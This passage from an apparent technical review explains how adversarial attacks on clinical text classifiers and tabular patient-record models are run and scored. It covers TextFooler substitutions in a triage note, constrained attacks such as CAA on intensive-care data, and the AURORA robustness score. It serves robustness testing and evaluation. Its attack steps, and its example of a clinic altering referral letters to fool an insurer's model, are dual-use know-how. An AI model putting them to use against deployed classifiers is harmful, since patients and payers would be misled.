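The final text reads: "Patient taking aspirin 5 mg daily slipped this morning, bumped her left shrine, feels well and denies headache." The toolkit records a success with two of 18 words changed.

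Any nurse would notice "shrine". "Aspirin" reads naturally, but it is a more serious problem for the test because it changes the correct answer. Under the clinic's rule, a patient on aspirin who has no symptoms can stay at home, so the model's answer was right for the altered text. Coumadin, a brand name for warfarin, was the only substitute that still described the same patient, and it did not change the label.

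Other words in the note carry the same risk:

| What changes | Example | Correct urgency afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| drug | warfarin → aspirin | lower |
| dose | 5 mg → 50 mg | higher, because of a probable overdose |
| side of the body | left → right | the same, but a scan request would now be wrong |
| negation | denies → reports | higher, because of a headache after a head injury |

When an edit changes a dose or a negation, a triage model that raises its urgency level is correct, but the goal function counts any new label as a successful attack.

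TextFooler's constraints block some word swaps that change a text's meaning. Counter-fitting should separate "left" from "right", and the rule about common words usually keeps "no" and "not" unchanged. Neither helps much with drug names or numbers, because different drugs or numbers appear in nearly identical sentences. The recipe skips the sentence-level check for texts shorter than 15 words, so a brief message from a patient gets only the word-level checks.

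Some other attacks use a language model to predict a word for the gap, and "left" and "right" fit the gap in the nurse's note equally well. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. Comparing whole sentences doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) warns that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score.

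Invalid substitutes can also do harm after the test. If a developer trains the classifier on the altered note with its original label, "emergency", the classifier learns to treat aspirin like warfarin.

### What the reported rate depends on

An attack success rate of 85% means that one search method, with a limited number of queries, found a text that changed the model's label for 85% of the inputs it attacked. The method searched only texts allowed by one set of substitutes and thresholds.

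Before filtering, that set contains (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T substitutes for each word (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). For the nurse's 18 words and 50 substitutes each, that is about 5 × 10³⁰ versions. TextFooler's search would make at most about 900 queries, so it would leave nearly all of them untested.

Yoo and colleagues then varied the search method and the substitutes separately. Their target was BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that researchers often trained further to classify text, here as positive or negative Yelp reviews. The success rates were:

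| Search method | Embedding neighbours | WordNet synonyms | HowNet substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| One word at a time, TextFooler's ranking | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% |

WordNet and HowNet are dictionaries that group words by meaning. The similarity checks also differed somewhat between the columns. With TextFooler's ranking, the success rate ranged from 33.7% to 91.9% depending on the column. Particle swarm, which improves a population of altered texts at once, added 13.5 points in the first column but needed over 100 times as many queries. So one tester may report a higher success rate than another only because they allowed looser substitutes.

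Accuracy under attack depends just as much on the attack recipe. Morris and colleagues ran several attacks on a small, older type of network that classified 77.3% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under an attack that imitates typing errors in a limited number of words, 25.5% under BAE, which takes substitute words from a language model, and 2.2% under TextFooler. Further training on TextFooler's output raised accuracy under TextFooler to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered text to 61.9%.

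A detail of the code can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. In the nurse's note, swapping in "shrine" might give a text with a similarity of 0.91 to the original, and then swapping in "aspirin" might give one with a similarity of 0.90 to the "shrine" version. Both swaps pass the 0.84 limit, though the final text might score only 0.82 against the original. When they compared every version with the original at the same thresholds, the success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

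TextAttack's classification recipes use the model's score for every label to rank words, but a chatbot may return only text. The toolkit also saves the model's output for each text and reuses it. If a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the toolkit can therefore record a single chance error as a successful attack.

### What human readers made of the altered texts

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups asked people to check the texts that these attacks produced. The studies used short texts, such as reviews, and older classifiers, so the attacks' success rates are weak evidence about current language models. The findings about the attacks themselves still matter because the toolkit's recipes contain the same thresholds.

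In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and those of an attack based on a genetic algorithm 2.70. Both were below the researchers' minimum of 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The changes also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases.

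The researchers then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The search method stayed the same, but success rates against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20%:

| Texts | Original constraints | Adjusted constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
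| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word similarity constraint accounted for most of the fall in the success rate. On the IMDB reviews, removing it alone brought the rate back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing only the sentence constraint and 15.0% for removing only the grammar checker. This is useful for clinical testing because a grammar checker would reject many real notes, which clinicians write in fragments and abbreviations.

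However, the lower rates may be too low, because a strict threshold also excludes good substitutes. In the invented example, a minimum score of 0.9 would reject "aspirin" at 0.62, but also "Coumadin" at 0.86, which is a good substitute. Hauser and colleagues make the same objection, since their raters accepted some substitutions with much lower scores.

Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that individual word substitutions preserved meaning. TextFooler did best of the four attacks they examined, but only 24% of its substitutions shown in context scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). An attack usually changes several words, and they counted it as valid only if every change was. If substitutions are independent, the chance that all are valid is 0.24 for one change, 0.24² ≈ 0.06 for two and 0.24³ ≈ 0.01 for three. Averaging over the number of words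 each attack changed, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning. Substitutions in the same text are not independent, but the researchers argue that this probably makes their estimate overstate the share of valid attacks.

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about the output of nine attacks from TextAttack. Participants decided whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They judged the sentiment correctly for 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of originals. They identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, but also mistook 21.4% of the originals for altered texts.

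Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. The figure was 55.4% for BAE and another attack that takes its substitutes from a language model, barely better than guessing between two labels. The share of words changed did not affect whether people chose the right label, so limiting the number of changes doesn't reliably ensure validity.

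In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found even stronger evidence in TextFooler's favour. They asked people to fool a film-review classifier by swapping words without changing the meaning, and ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. The participants succeeded on about 49% of the reviews and TextFooler on 99.4%. Independent judges found that 93% of TextFooler's successful texts kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of those written by people.

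The share of TextFooler's texts judged valid was therefore about 4% or 93%, depending mainly on what the researchers asked. Hauser and colleagues, who found the lower figure, asked whether every substitution preserved the meaning, while Mozes and colleagues asked whether the review as a whole was still positive or negative. Multiplying each figure by the success rate in the same study gives valid failures on about 4% of Yelp reviews and 92% of film reviews. A long review can keep its overall sentiment after several bad substitutions because many other words express the same sentiment. Bad substitutions matter much more in clinical text. In the nurse's note, one word determines the correct answer, so a tester has to check the individual facts as well as the overall impression.

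### Rewordings written by language models

Recent medical robustness tests often ask a language model to rewrite the whole text instead of swapping words from a list. The result usually reads naturally, but a fluent rewrite can change a fact without anyone noticing. *MedVAL* (2025) found that models sometimes diverged from the change they were asked to make, so its physicians graded each text without regard to the instruction that produced it.

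Many testers specify what has to stay fixed. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical question answering, requires light rewordings to keep every medical entity, number and qualifier, and automatically rejects those that do not. One of its examples replaces a reduced eGFR, a laboratory measure of kidney function, with "kidneys not great". Patients talk that way, but the phrase is less precise, which could change the answer to a question about drug dosing.

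Alkaeed and colleagues replaced similarity scores with a test of logical implication. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten rewordings of each of 200 medical exam questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three smaller models then estimated the probability that the original implied the rewording, and the reverse. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models put both probabilities at 0.85 or higher. A rewording that changed "has chest pain" to "denies chest pain" should fail this test, even though the sentences look similar.

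Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the filter. A clinician reviewed all of these and accepted 1,761, or 99%. This suggests that few invalid rewordings got through, though it rests on one clinician's judgement. Nobody reviewed the 224 that the filter rejected. Some may have been valid, and if those were the most unusual, the final test is easier than it should be.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, checked validity by giving the altered cases to physicians. They used GPT-4o to change the patient's gender or tone in triage cases. Three physicians judged each reviewed version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. On those cases, average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for physicians, but fell by 3.6 for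 GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, both models from 2024.

The physicians' recommendations were stable partly because the researchers had removed the cases where the majority changed its mind. The models' losses are more informative, since they occurred on cases where a change of recommendation was hard to justify. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. For example, a worse headache may not change whether a patient should see a doctor, but it may change how soon.

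Conversely, an edit can change the clinical facts without changing the correct answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) altered exam questions by, for example, reversing a negation or swapping "mild" and "severe". Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer at least defensible for 98.5% of them. In one question, "acute" mountain sickness became "chronic" mountain sickness, but the same drug could still be the best of the four options. Comparing meanings would have ruled out such an edit, even though it is a valid perturbation under the definition used here, provided the edited question still makes sense.

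The clinicians agreed much less on finer distinctions. One was lenient and the other strict, and with three labels to choose from, their kappa was only 0.18 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence. It helps to ask reviewers a narrower question, such as whether the correct answer has changed, and to report how often they agree.

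A tester can also avoid having to preserve a text's meaning by changing it on purpose. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) inserts known edits into radiology reports and measures whether models that summarise the reports for patients detect them. A model fails this test if it does not react to the edits. The tester still has to confirm that each edit is a real error, but that is often easier than proving that two texts mean the same thing.

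### When an unnatural input still matters

Even a nonsensical text can expose a weakness in a classifier. If replacing "temple" with "shrine" lowers the emergency probability, the classifier depends on the exact word "temple" more than it should. Whether that matters in practice depends on who might send such a text and who else will read it.

An attack's success rate matters most when someone is trying to manipulate the model. Suppose an insurer's model reads referral letters and approves payment automatically. A dishonest clinic could run an attack on its own letters, and strange wording would not stop it if no person reads them. Morris and colleagues give a similar example, in which people who share illegal PDFs don't mind that the text has been visibly altered. If a person does check each letter, the attack also has to look natural, and Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that its practical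 success rate is then lower than the reported one. A clinic that changes "aspirin" to "warfarin" has falsified the record. A model that reads the altered letter correctly would still give the wrong answer for the patient, and robustness to rewording would not prevent that.

In ordinary use, nobody searches thousands of substitutes for the most harmful one, so a 90% success rate with odd synonyms is almost useless for estimating how often patients would get the wrong advice. For that, a tester needs rewordings that patients really use and some idea of how common each one is. A broad set of substitutes is more informative when a thorough search finds no successful attack, because the ordinary rewordings in the set are then probably safe too.

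Dictation software, autocorrect and machine translation can also produce sentences that look computer-altered, even when there is no attacker. Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler tends to choose words that are rare in the classifier's training data. In the news data, the words it replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, compared with 18 for the substitutes. Patients use rare words too, such as foreign brand names and regional slang. A tester who finds that "shrine" lowers the emergency probability could repeat the test with unusual words that patients might use for the side of the head, and have a clinician confirm that the correct answer stays the same.

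## What do attack toolkits measure on tabular data?

An attack on a table changes numbers and categories instead of words, and it can easily produce a record that no patient could have. The best-known toolkits come from research on images, where almost any combination of pixel values is still a valid image. When a tester runs them on patient records without adjustment, the results mostly show how the model reacts to impossible rows. Newer tools restrict the attack to rows that obey written rules, so their results depend on how complete the rules are and how well the attack searches the rows they allow.

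### Three general-purpose toolkits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source library with dozens of attacks. It works with neural networks and with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three widely used packages for gradient-boosted trees. It supports tabular data, but many of its attacks and defences, such as a defence that compresses the input as a JPEG, make sense only for images or audio.

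Foolbox groups many of its attacks by the distance measure they use. Besides the straight-line and largest-change distances, it has L0, which counts the changed values, and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes. It also offers random noise and image operations such as blurring, lowering the contrast and inverting every pixel. Foolbox runs natively on models built in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, which developers mainly use for neural networks. An older version of its interface used the word "image" for every input.

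The reference page for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a third library, lists one budget ε, one norm, and one minimum and maximum that apply to every input value. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, CleverHans keeps all values between 0 and 1 by default. The project's example of a good report gives the attack's name, "a max-norm eps of 0.3" and an accuracy of 71.3%. In an image, 0.3 is a change in brightness, but in a patient's record it can't be interpreted unless the tester explains how each column was scaled.

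Most attacks in these libraries therefore assume that one distance measure suits every column and that a column can take any value within its range. Many also assume that the model has a usable gradient. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack in both ART and Foolbox, doesn't need the model's gradient but still makes the other two assumptions.

### What breaks on a patient's row

A patient record might describe a 67-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, with a body mass index (BMI) of 25.7, a blood pressure of 96/70, a heart rate of 104 and a lactate of 2.4. The tester must put these values on a common scale before a single perturbation budget can cover them all.

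The usual method is to rescale every column to run from 0 to 1, but the scale then depends on the most extreme values in the data. If lactate runs from 0.3 to 10.3, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 1.0. Adding one patient with a lactate of 30 would raise the allowed change to about 3.0. Scaling by measurement error avoids this problem, but the tester has to find the error for each column first.

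Other problems remain even with a sensible scale:

| Property of the row | What an image attack may return |
|---|---|
| Categories | 0.6 of a surgical admission and 0.5 of a medical one |
| Whole numbers | 2.3 previous admissions |
| Fixed attributes | age 61 instead of 67 |
| Ordered columns | systolic pressure 82, diastolic 85 |
| Computed columns | weight 66 kg, height unchanged, BMI still 25.7 |

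The first row of the table comes from one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can put a 1 in two columns at once or a fraction in both.

Fixed attributes are the easiest to handle. Holistic AI's implementation of HopSkipJump accepts a mask that keeps chosen columns unchanged. Whether to mask age depends on the test. A test of changes between two blood samples would hold age fixed, while a test of data-entry errors might let it vary, because a clerk can mistype a date of birth. A mask can't express a relation between columns, such as systolic blood pressure being higher than diastolic. Freezing both columns would preserve that order, but it would also prevent the tester from studying errors in blood pressure.

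### Why tree ensembles give no gradient

Suppose a sepsis model sums the outputs of three small decision trees. The first adds 0.4 if lactate is above 2.0, the second adds 0.3 if heart rate is above 100, and the third adds 0.5 if lactate is above 4.0. The patient above scores 0.7, which exceeds the alert threshold of 0.5.

Changing the patient's lactate from 2.4 to 2.3 or 2.5 leaves the score at 0.7, and so does a small change in heart rate. The gradient is therefore zero, but lowering lactate to 2.0 would reduce the score to 0.3 and cancel the alert.

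Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), another attack in ART, has the same problem even though it estimates the gradient from the model's scores. It makes a tiny change to an input, compares the two scores and uses the difference to estimate the slope, but the difference is zero unless the change crosses a cut-off.

A single decision tree is easy to attack without gradients. In a tutorial, ART starts at the leaf the input reached, goes up one step, and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different prediction. It then changes only the values that keep the input from reaching that leaf. For example, the row (4, 4, 1, 1) becomes (4, 1.9, 0.9, 1). By default, the new values lie 0.001 beyond the tree's cut-offs. According to the tutorial, a large margin could push them outside the normal range.

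This method doesn't transfer directly to an ensemble. Reaching a new leaf in one tree changes only one of the many outputs that the model adds up, and the same edit can move the row to different leaves in other trees. A tester can instead use HopSkipJump, run an evolutionary search, or build altered rows against a neural network and try them on the ensemble.

### How to write and repair constraints

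Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack* presents an attack (CAA) that takes a list of rules along with the model. The rules specify which columns can't change, each column's minimum and maximum, whether it holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories, and how columns relate to each other. These relations can use arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". They can also refer to a column's original value, so a tester could require that the number of previous admissions never falls.

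The attack converts each relation into a penalty, which is zero if the row obeys the rule and grows as the row gets further from obeying it. Here are the penalties for the impossible values in the last two rows of the table above:

| Rule | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| diastolic ≤ systolic | max(0, diastolic − systolic) | 85 − 82 = 3 |
| BMI = weight ÷ height² | size of the difference between the two sides | 25.7 − 24.2 = 1.5 |
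| both rules hold | sum of the penalties | 4.5 |
| at least one rule holds | smaller of the penalties | 1.5 |

A strict inequality, such as diastolic below systolic, adds a tiny constant to the difference, so that equal pressures also get a penalty.

Penalties push a row towards obeying an equation but rarely make the two sides exactly equal, so the attack also repairs equations directly. If an equation has a single column on its left, the attack overwrites that column with the value of the right-hand side, which here sets the BMI to 24.2. In an example from the documentation for TabularBench, a benchmark that uses CAA, column 0 must equal column 1 plus column 2, so the row (0, 1, 2) becomes (3, 1, 2). The repair step can't fix the blood pressures because an inequality doesn't specify a single correct value, so only the penalty pushes them back into order.

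Rounding can make a genuine row break a rule that requires exact equality. For example, the patient's weight and height give a BMI of 25.712, but her record lists 25.7. TabularBench therefore lets the tester set a tolerance.

### Constrained Adaptive Attack step by step

CAA first runs a gradient attack called CAPGD. If that fails on a row, it runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search that needs no gradient.

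1. CAPGD starts from the original row. It also runs from a random point within the budget, in case the rows around the original are all impossible and trap the search.
2. It computes the gradient of the model's loss minus the total penalty. Following this gradient makes the model's answer worse while keeping the row close to obeying the rules.
3. It moves the row along the gradient, pulls it back inside the budget, and adds part of the previous step's movement. The first steps are large, at twice the budget.
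4. It repairs the equations.
5. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving.
6. After ten steps, CAA checks the result. The attack succeeds only if the row obeys every rule, stays within the budget and gets the wrong label.
7. For the remaining rows, MOEVA creates a population of altered rows, then combines and mutates them. It favours rows with a low probability for the correct answer, a small change and a small penalty, and repeats this for 100 generations.

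If both stages fail, the row counts as correctly classified. An impossible row also counts as correctly classified, even if the model misclassified it. This follows from the definition of a valid perturbation, but it means that an attack that handles the rules badly makes the model look robust.

In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on data about botnets, networks of hijacked computers, measured robustness depended on the attack and how long it ran. The data has 756 columns and 360 rules. CAPGD alone left the accuracy of one neural network, TabNet, unchanged at 96.1%, while MOEVA reduced it to zero. Another neural network, RLN, still had a robust accuracy of 94.0% after MOEVA's default 100 generations, which would have made it one of the most robust models in the study. Its robust accuracy fell below 40% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000.

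### Results on intensive-care patients

The medical dataset in these experiments, WiDS, comes from a 2020 data-science competition. It has 186 columns and covers 91,713 intensive-care patients, and the model predicts whether each patient will survive. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the records of patients who died and whom the model had correctly flagged, so a successful attack makes a dying patient look like a survivor. The figures below are the percentage of dying patients that each network flagged, with a straight-line budget of 0.5.

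| Network | Original rows | After CAPGD | After CAA | Adversarially trained: original rows | Adversarially trained: after CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 45.9 | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 52.1 |
| STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 |

TabNet was the best of the five models on original rows and by far the worst under attack. An earlier gradient attack that also satisfied the rules reduced its figure only to 76.0%, so a tester using that attack would have missed nearly all of the weakness.

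The budget matters at least as much as the choice of network. TabTransformer flagged 61.9% of the dying patients with a budget of 0.25, 22.6% with a budget of 1, and 2.6% with a budget of 5. Simonetto and colleagues used the same budget for credit applications, web addresses and patients, and did not derive it from measurement error. The figures therefore compare networks under one attack, but don't estimate how often ordinary errors in a hospital record would make a network miss a dying patient.

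The table also covers adversarial training, which helped TabTransformer considerably, barely helped VIME and made STG worse. After adversarial training, TabNet flagged 98.4% of the patients who died, up from 79.7%, but it may have done so by raising more false alarms among the survivors. The table includes only patients who died, so a model that predicted death for everybody would score 100% in every column.

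### TabularBench

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) extended the comparison to over 200 models. They kept the same five types of network and added a dataset on malicious software to the four from the earlier work. They trained each type of network with and without adversarial training, using either real rows alone or real rows plus artificial ones from one of six generators. They then used CAA to attack the models on real rows only.

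Across the models for credit applications, accuracy on unaltered rows correlated only weakly with robustness under ordinary training (0.15), but more strongly under adversarial training (0.76). Cutmix, the simplest generator of artificial rows, most often gave the best robustness, in 7 of 20 comparisons. It takes two real rows with the same label and randomly mixes half of their values.

The benchmark also compared CAA with attacks that ignored the rules. Under ordinary training, a model's robustness to those attacks was unrelated to its robustness to attacks that followed the rules. A hospital that used a general-purpose toolkit to choose between two models could therefore easily pick the less robust one.

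A row can obey the rules and still be unrealistic. *Tabular Bench* lists 31 relations for the intensive-care data, all linear, meaning they only add, subtract or compare columns multiplied by constants. They can't include a rule such as BMI = weight ÷ height², and no linear rule captures how a failing kidney changes several blood results together. Some of the altered patient records may therefore be impossible in ways the listed relations don't rule out, which would make the networks look more fragile than they are.

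*Tabular Bench* also appears to contain a copying error. It gives STG's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data as 50.3%, the same as VIME's, but the earlier paper gives 63.8% and a later study by an overlapping team gives 63.6%.

### Trees and tabular foundation models

That later study is Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a large network that its developers train in advance on synthetic tables. To use it on a new task, a hospital gives it labelled rows from its own patients, called the context, and the model predicts new cases from them without further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, together with two kinds of tree ensemble. The table again gives the percentage of dying patients flagged in the intensive-care data:

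| Model | Original rows | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 49.3 | not applicable | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 80.4 | not applicable | 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

XGBoost is the closest of the four to the Epic Sepsis Model, which is also gradient-boosted. CAPGD needs a gradient, which trees don't have, so MOEVA alone made XGBoost lose more than half of its correct warnings. Both foundation models did slightly worse than XGBoost, and they lost more under the full attack than under CAPGD alone. When Djilani and colleagues gave MOEVA more generations, the foundation models' robust accuracy on this dataset fell further, so the figures in the last column are upper bounds.

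An attacker doesn't need access to the trees. Djilani and colleagues built altered rows against one model and tested them on another. Rows built against TabNet reduced the random forest from 49.3% to 11.9%, almost as far as the direct attack did, but reduced XGBoost only to 67.4%. Rows built against TabICL reduced XGBoost to 56.7%. A hospital could use these transfer attacks as an easy first test of a commercial model it can't inspect, though a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness because results varied widely between pairs of models.

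Djilani and colleagues defended a foundation model in a new way, by replacing some of its context rows with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. They left the network unchanged. On credit applications, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2%. It worked better than adversarial training of the foundation model's own parameters, but an adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5% on the same data.

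### Effectiveness against imperceptibility

A person can't see a tiny change to a pixel, but anyone who reads a table can see that a 2.4 has become a 2.9. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, therefore measured how conspicuous a change is as well as how often it works. They ran five image attacks and a Gaussian noise baseline on four models and 11 datasets, and defined four measures:

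- Proximity is the distance between the original and altered rows.
- Sparsity is the number of changed columns.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how columns vary together.
- Sensitivity divides each column's change by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results, so a change counts for more in a column that normally varies little.

Deviation adds the most for clinical data. Suppose systolic and diastolic pressure, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by one standard deviation, the straight-line distance is 1.41 and the Mahalanobis distance is 1.05. If systolic pressure falls by one standard deviation while diastolic rises by one, the straight-line distance is still 1.41, but the Mahalanobis distance is 3.16. With two columns and a 5% significance level, a change counts as an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2.45,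 so only the second change does.

None of the four measures tests whether a row is possible. Swapping a male patient's sex code while leaving his prostate cancer in the record creates an impossible row but changes few columns. A real patient may look like an outlier because of a rare combination of results.

He et al. found that attacks differ in whether they favour success or inconspicuous changes. On income and criminal-defendant records, the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a close relative of PGD succeeded more often than Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that works. On electricity price data, nearly every attack did well. Attacks needed larger changes to succeed against the two transformer networks than against the simpler models, most clearly on the income data.

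The success rate also counts rows that the model misclassified before the attack. Logistic regression classified only 63.7% of one physics dataset correctly, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.3%. Only one of the 11 datasets is medical. It contains 569 breast tumours, of which 114 were available for the attacks.

### AURORA

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool meant to combine attack success and realism in a single robustness score from 0 to 100. AURORA runs several attacks on a model and discounts the results if the altered rows are too far from the originals.

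They demonstrated it on a CatBoost model, another gradient-boosted ensemble, that sorts network traffic into normal connections and types of intrusion. The model uses only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test rows correctly. These are the results for attacks that aimed at any wrong label:

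| Attack | Rules | Typical distance | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack | none | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.10% |
| HopSkipJump | applied after the search | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | applied after the search | 2.0 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | built into the attack | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| ZOO | with or without | 0 | 0% | 0% |

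Without rules, HopSkipJump put numbers as large as 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. The version with rules ran the same search, then rounded byte counts to whole numbers and kept only the highest value in each group of category columns. Because the search did not account for these corrections, some rows that had fooled the model no longer did so afterwards. A2PM used category combinations and ranges that Silva and colleagues had specified in advance. It changed more than twice as many predictions and took 0.17 seconds instead of 196. ZOO never succeeded, as expected for a model whose score is flat almost everywhere.

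It would be easy to read the 0.12% as the share of altered rows that were possible, but AURORA doesn't count possible rows. It calculates a threshold for an acceptable distance, here 4.03, and a weight that shrinks as the distance grows beyond it. For distances more than twice the threshold T, with x for the excess over it, the formula is

weight = T ÷ [20 × (x − T/2)]

For HopSkipJump, x = 147.22 − 4.03 = 143.19, which gives a weight of about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives 0.12%, but the true share of possible rows could be zero.

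The final score combines three percentages:

score = 100 − (A + B + C) ÷ 3

A is the discounted success rate of attacks meant to produce one particular wrong label, here "normal traffic". B is the discounted share of changed predictions, and C is the relative loss of accuracy. AURORA reports the score for the average over all attacks and for the most effective attack on each measure.

| Attacks used | Average | Worst case |
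|---|---|---|
| Versions with rules, plus A2PM | 65 ("robust") | 13 ("not robust") |
| Original versions without rules | 83 ("very robust") | 73 ("robust") |

The same model looks safest when the tester chooses the wrong attacks. Silva and colleagues make this point and warn against treating the score of 83 as a verdict on the model. This happens because AURORA discounts A and B but not C. For the original attacks, the worst-case score is therefore 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) ÷ 3 ≈ 73. Even if impossible rows destroyed all of the model's accuracy, C would be 100 and the score would fall only to about 67, which still counts as "robust". Discounting C as well would make the problem worse by raising the score to nearly 100. If a set of attacks produces only impossible rows, it hasn't tested the model on possible ones, and the tester should not report a score.

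A related flaw of the average is that a developer could raise it by adding attacks that don't work. ZOO never changed a prediction, and including it raises the average score from the published results from about 54 to 65. Adding such attacks can't raise the worst-case score of 13, which comes entirely from A2PM: 100 − (84.53 + 89.20 + 88.62) ÷ 3 ≈ 13.

The threshold is also very loose. AURORA adds up the medians of the scaled numerical features, then adds 2 for each categorical feature because switching categories changes two columns. The traffic data have two categorical features, so the threshold is 2 × 2 + 0.03 = 4.03. An attack can change both the protocol and the connection state, for a distance of 4, and still get full credit. The typical row from HopSkipJump with rules changed both, so it describes a different connection rather than a slightly altered one. The 42.9% may therefore include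 many rows whose correct label had changed. AURORA also doesn't check whether the two new categories can occur together. For example, a connection can end in a reset under TCP but not under UDP.

Some impossible rows are not discounted. As Silva and colleagues describe the method, the extra penalty for an invalid category applies only when the distance already exceeds the threshold. A row with two protocols switched on at once differs from the original by only 1, so it would count in full.

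The threshold becomes looser as a table gains categories. A hospital record with 20 categorical columns would have a threshold of at least 40, so an attack could change the patient's sex, diagnosis, ward and every other category and still get full credit. AURORA's rules cover whole numbers and one-hot categories but not relations between columns, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work, so it would also give full credit to an altered record with a blood pressure of 82/85.

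## How is a test designed and scored for a particular clinical use?

General-purpose toolkits leave the most important choices to the tester: which changes to allow, how large they can be, and how many failures are too many. A test for a particular clinical use has to start from the errors that would harm patients and the ways inputs will vary in that use.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. A biomedical foundation model is a large model trained on medical or biological data and adapted to many tasks. Xian and colleagues examined over 50 of these models and found no robustness tests for about 31%. The most common evidence of robustness, found for 33%, was similar performance on several datasets. This guarantees little because the relationships between the datasets are usually unknown.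 Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites.

They propose giving each task a "robustness specification", a list of the situations in which the model must keep working. Each item needs a way to degrade the input and a performance measure that should hold up when the input is degraded. Their example for a chatbot that handles non-prescription medicines has nine items, including typing errors, incomplete patient information, drug interactions, conversations of up to 12 turns and questions about drugs that don't exist. For some items, such as a request for a prescription drug, the correct response is to refuse.

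A distance-bounded test of a model that reads health records would allow any text within a certain number of character edits of the original. Xian and colleagues would instead misspell words and substitute medical terms, because texts within a distance limit may not resemble real ones. A distance limit can also exclude common variation, since a patient who describes the same pain in different words may change nearly every character.

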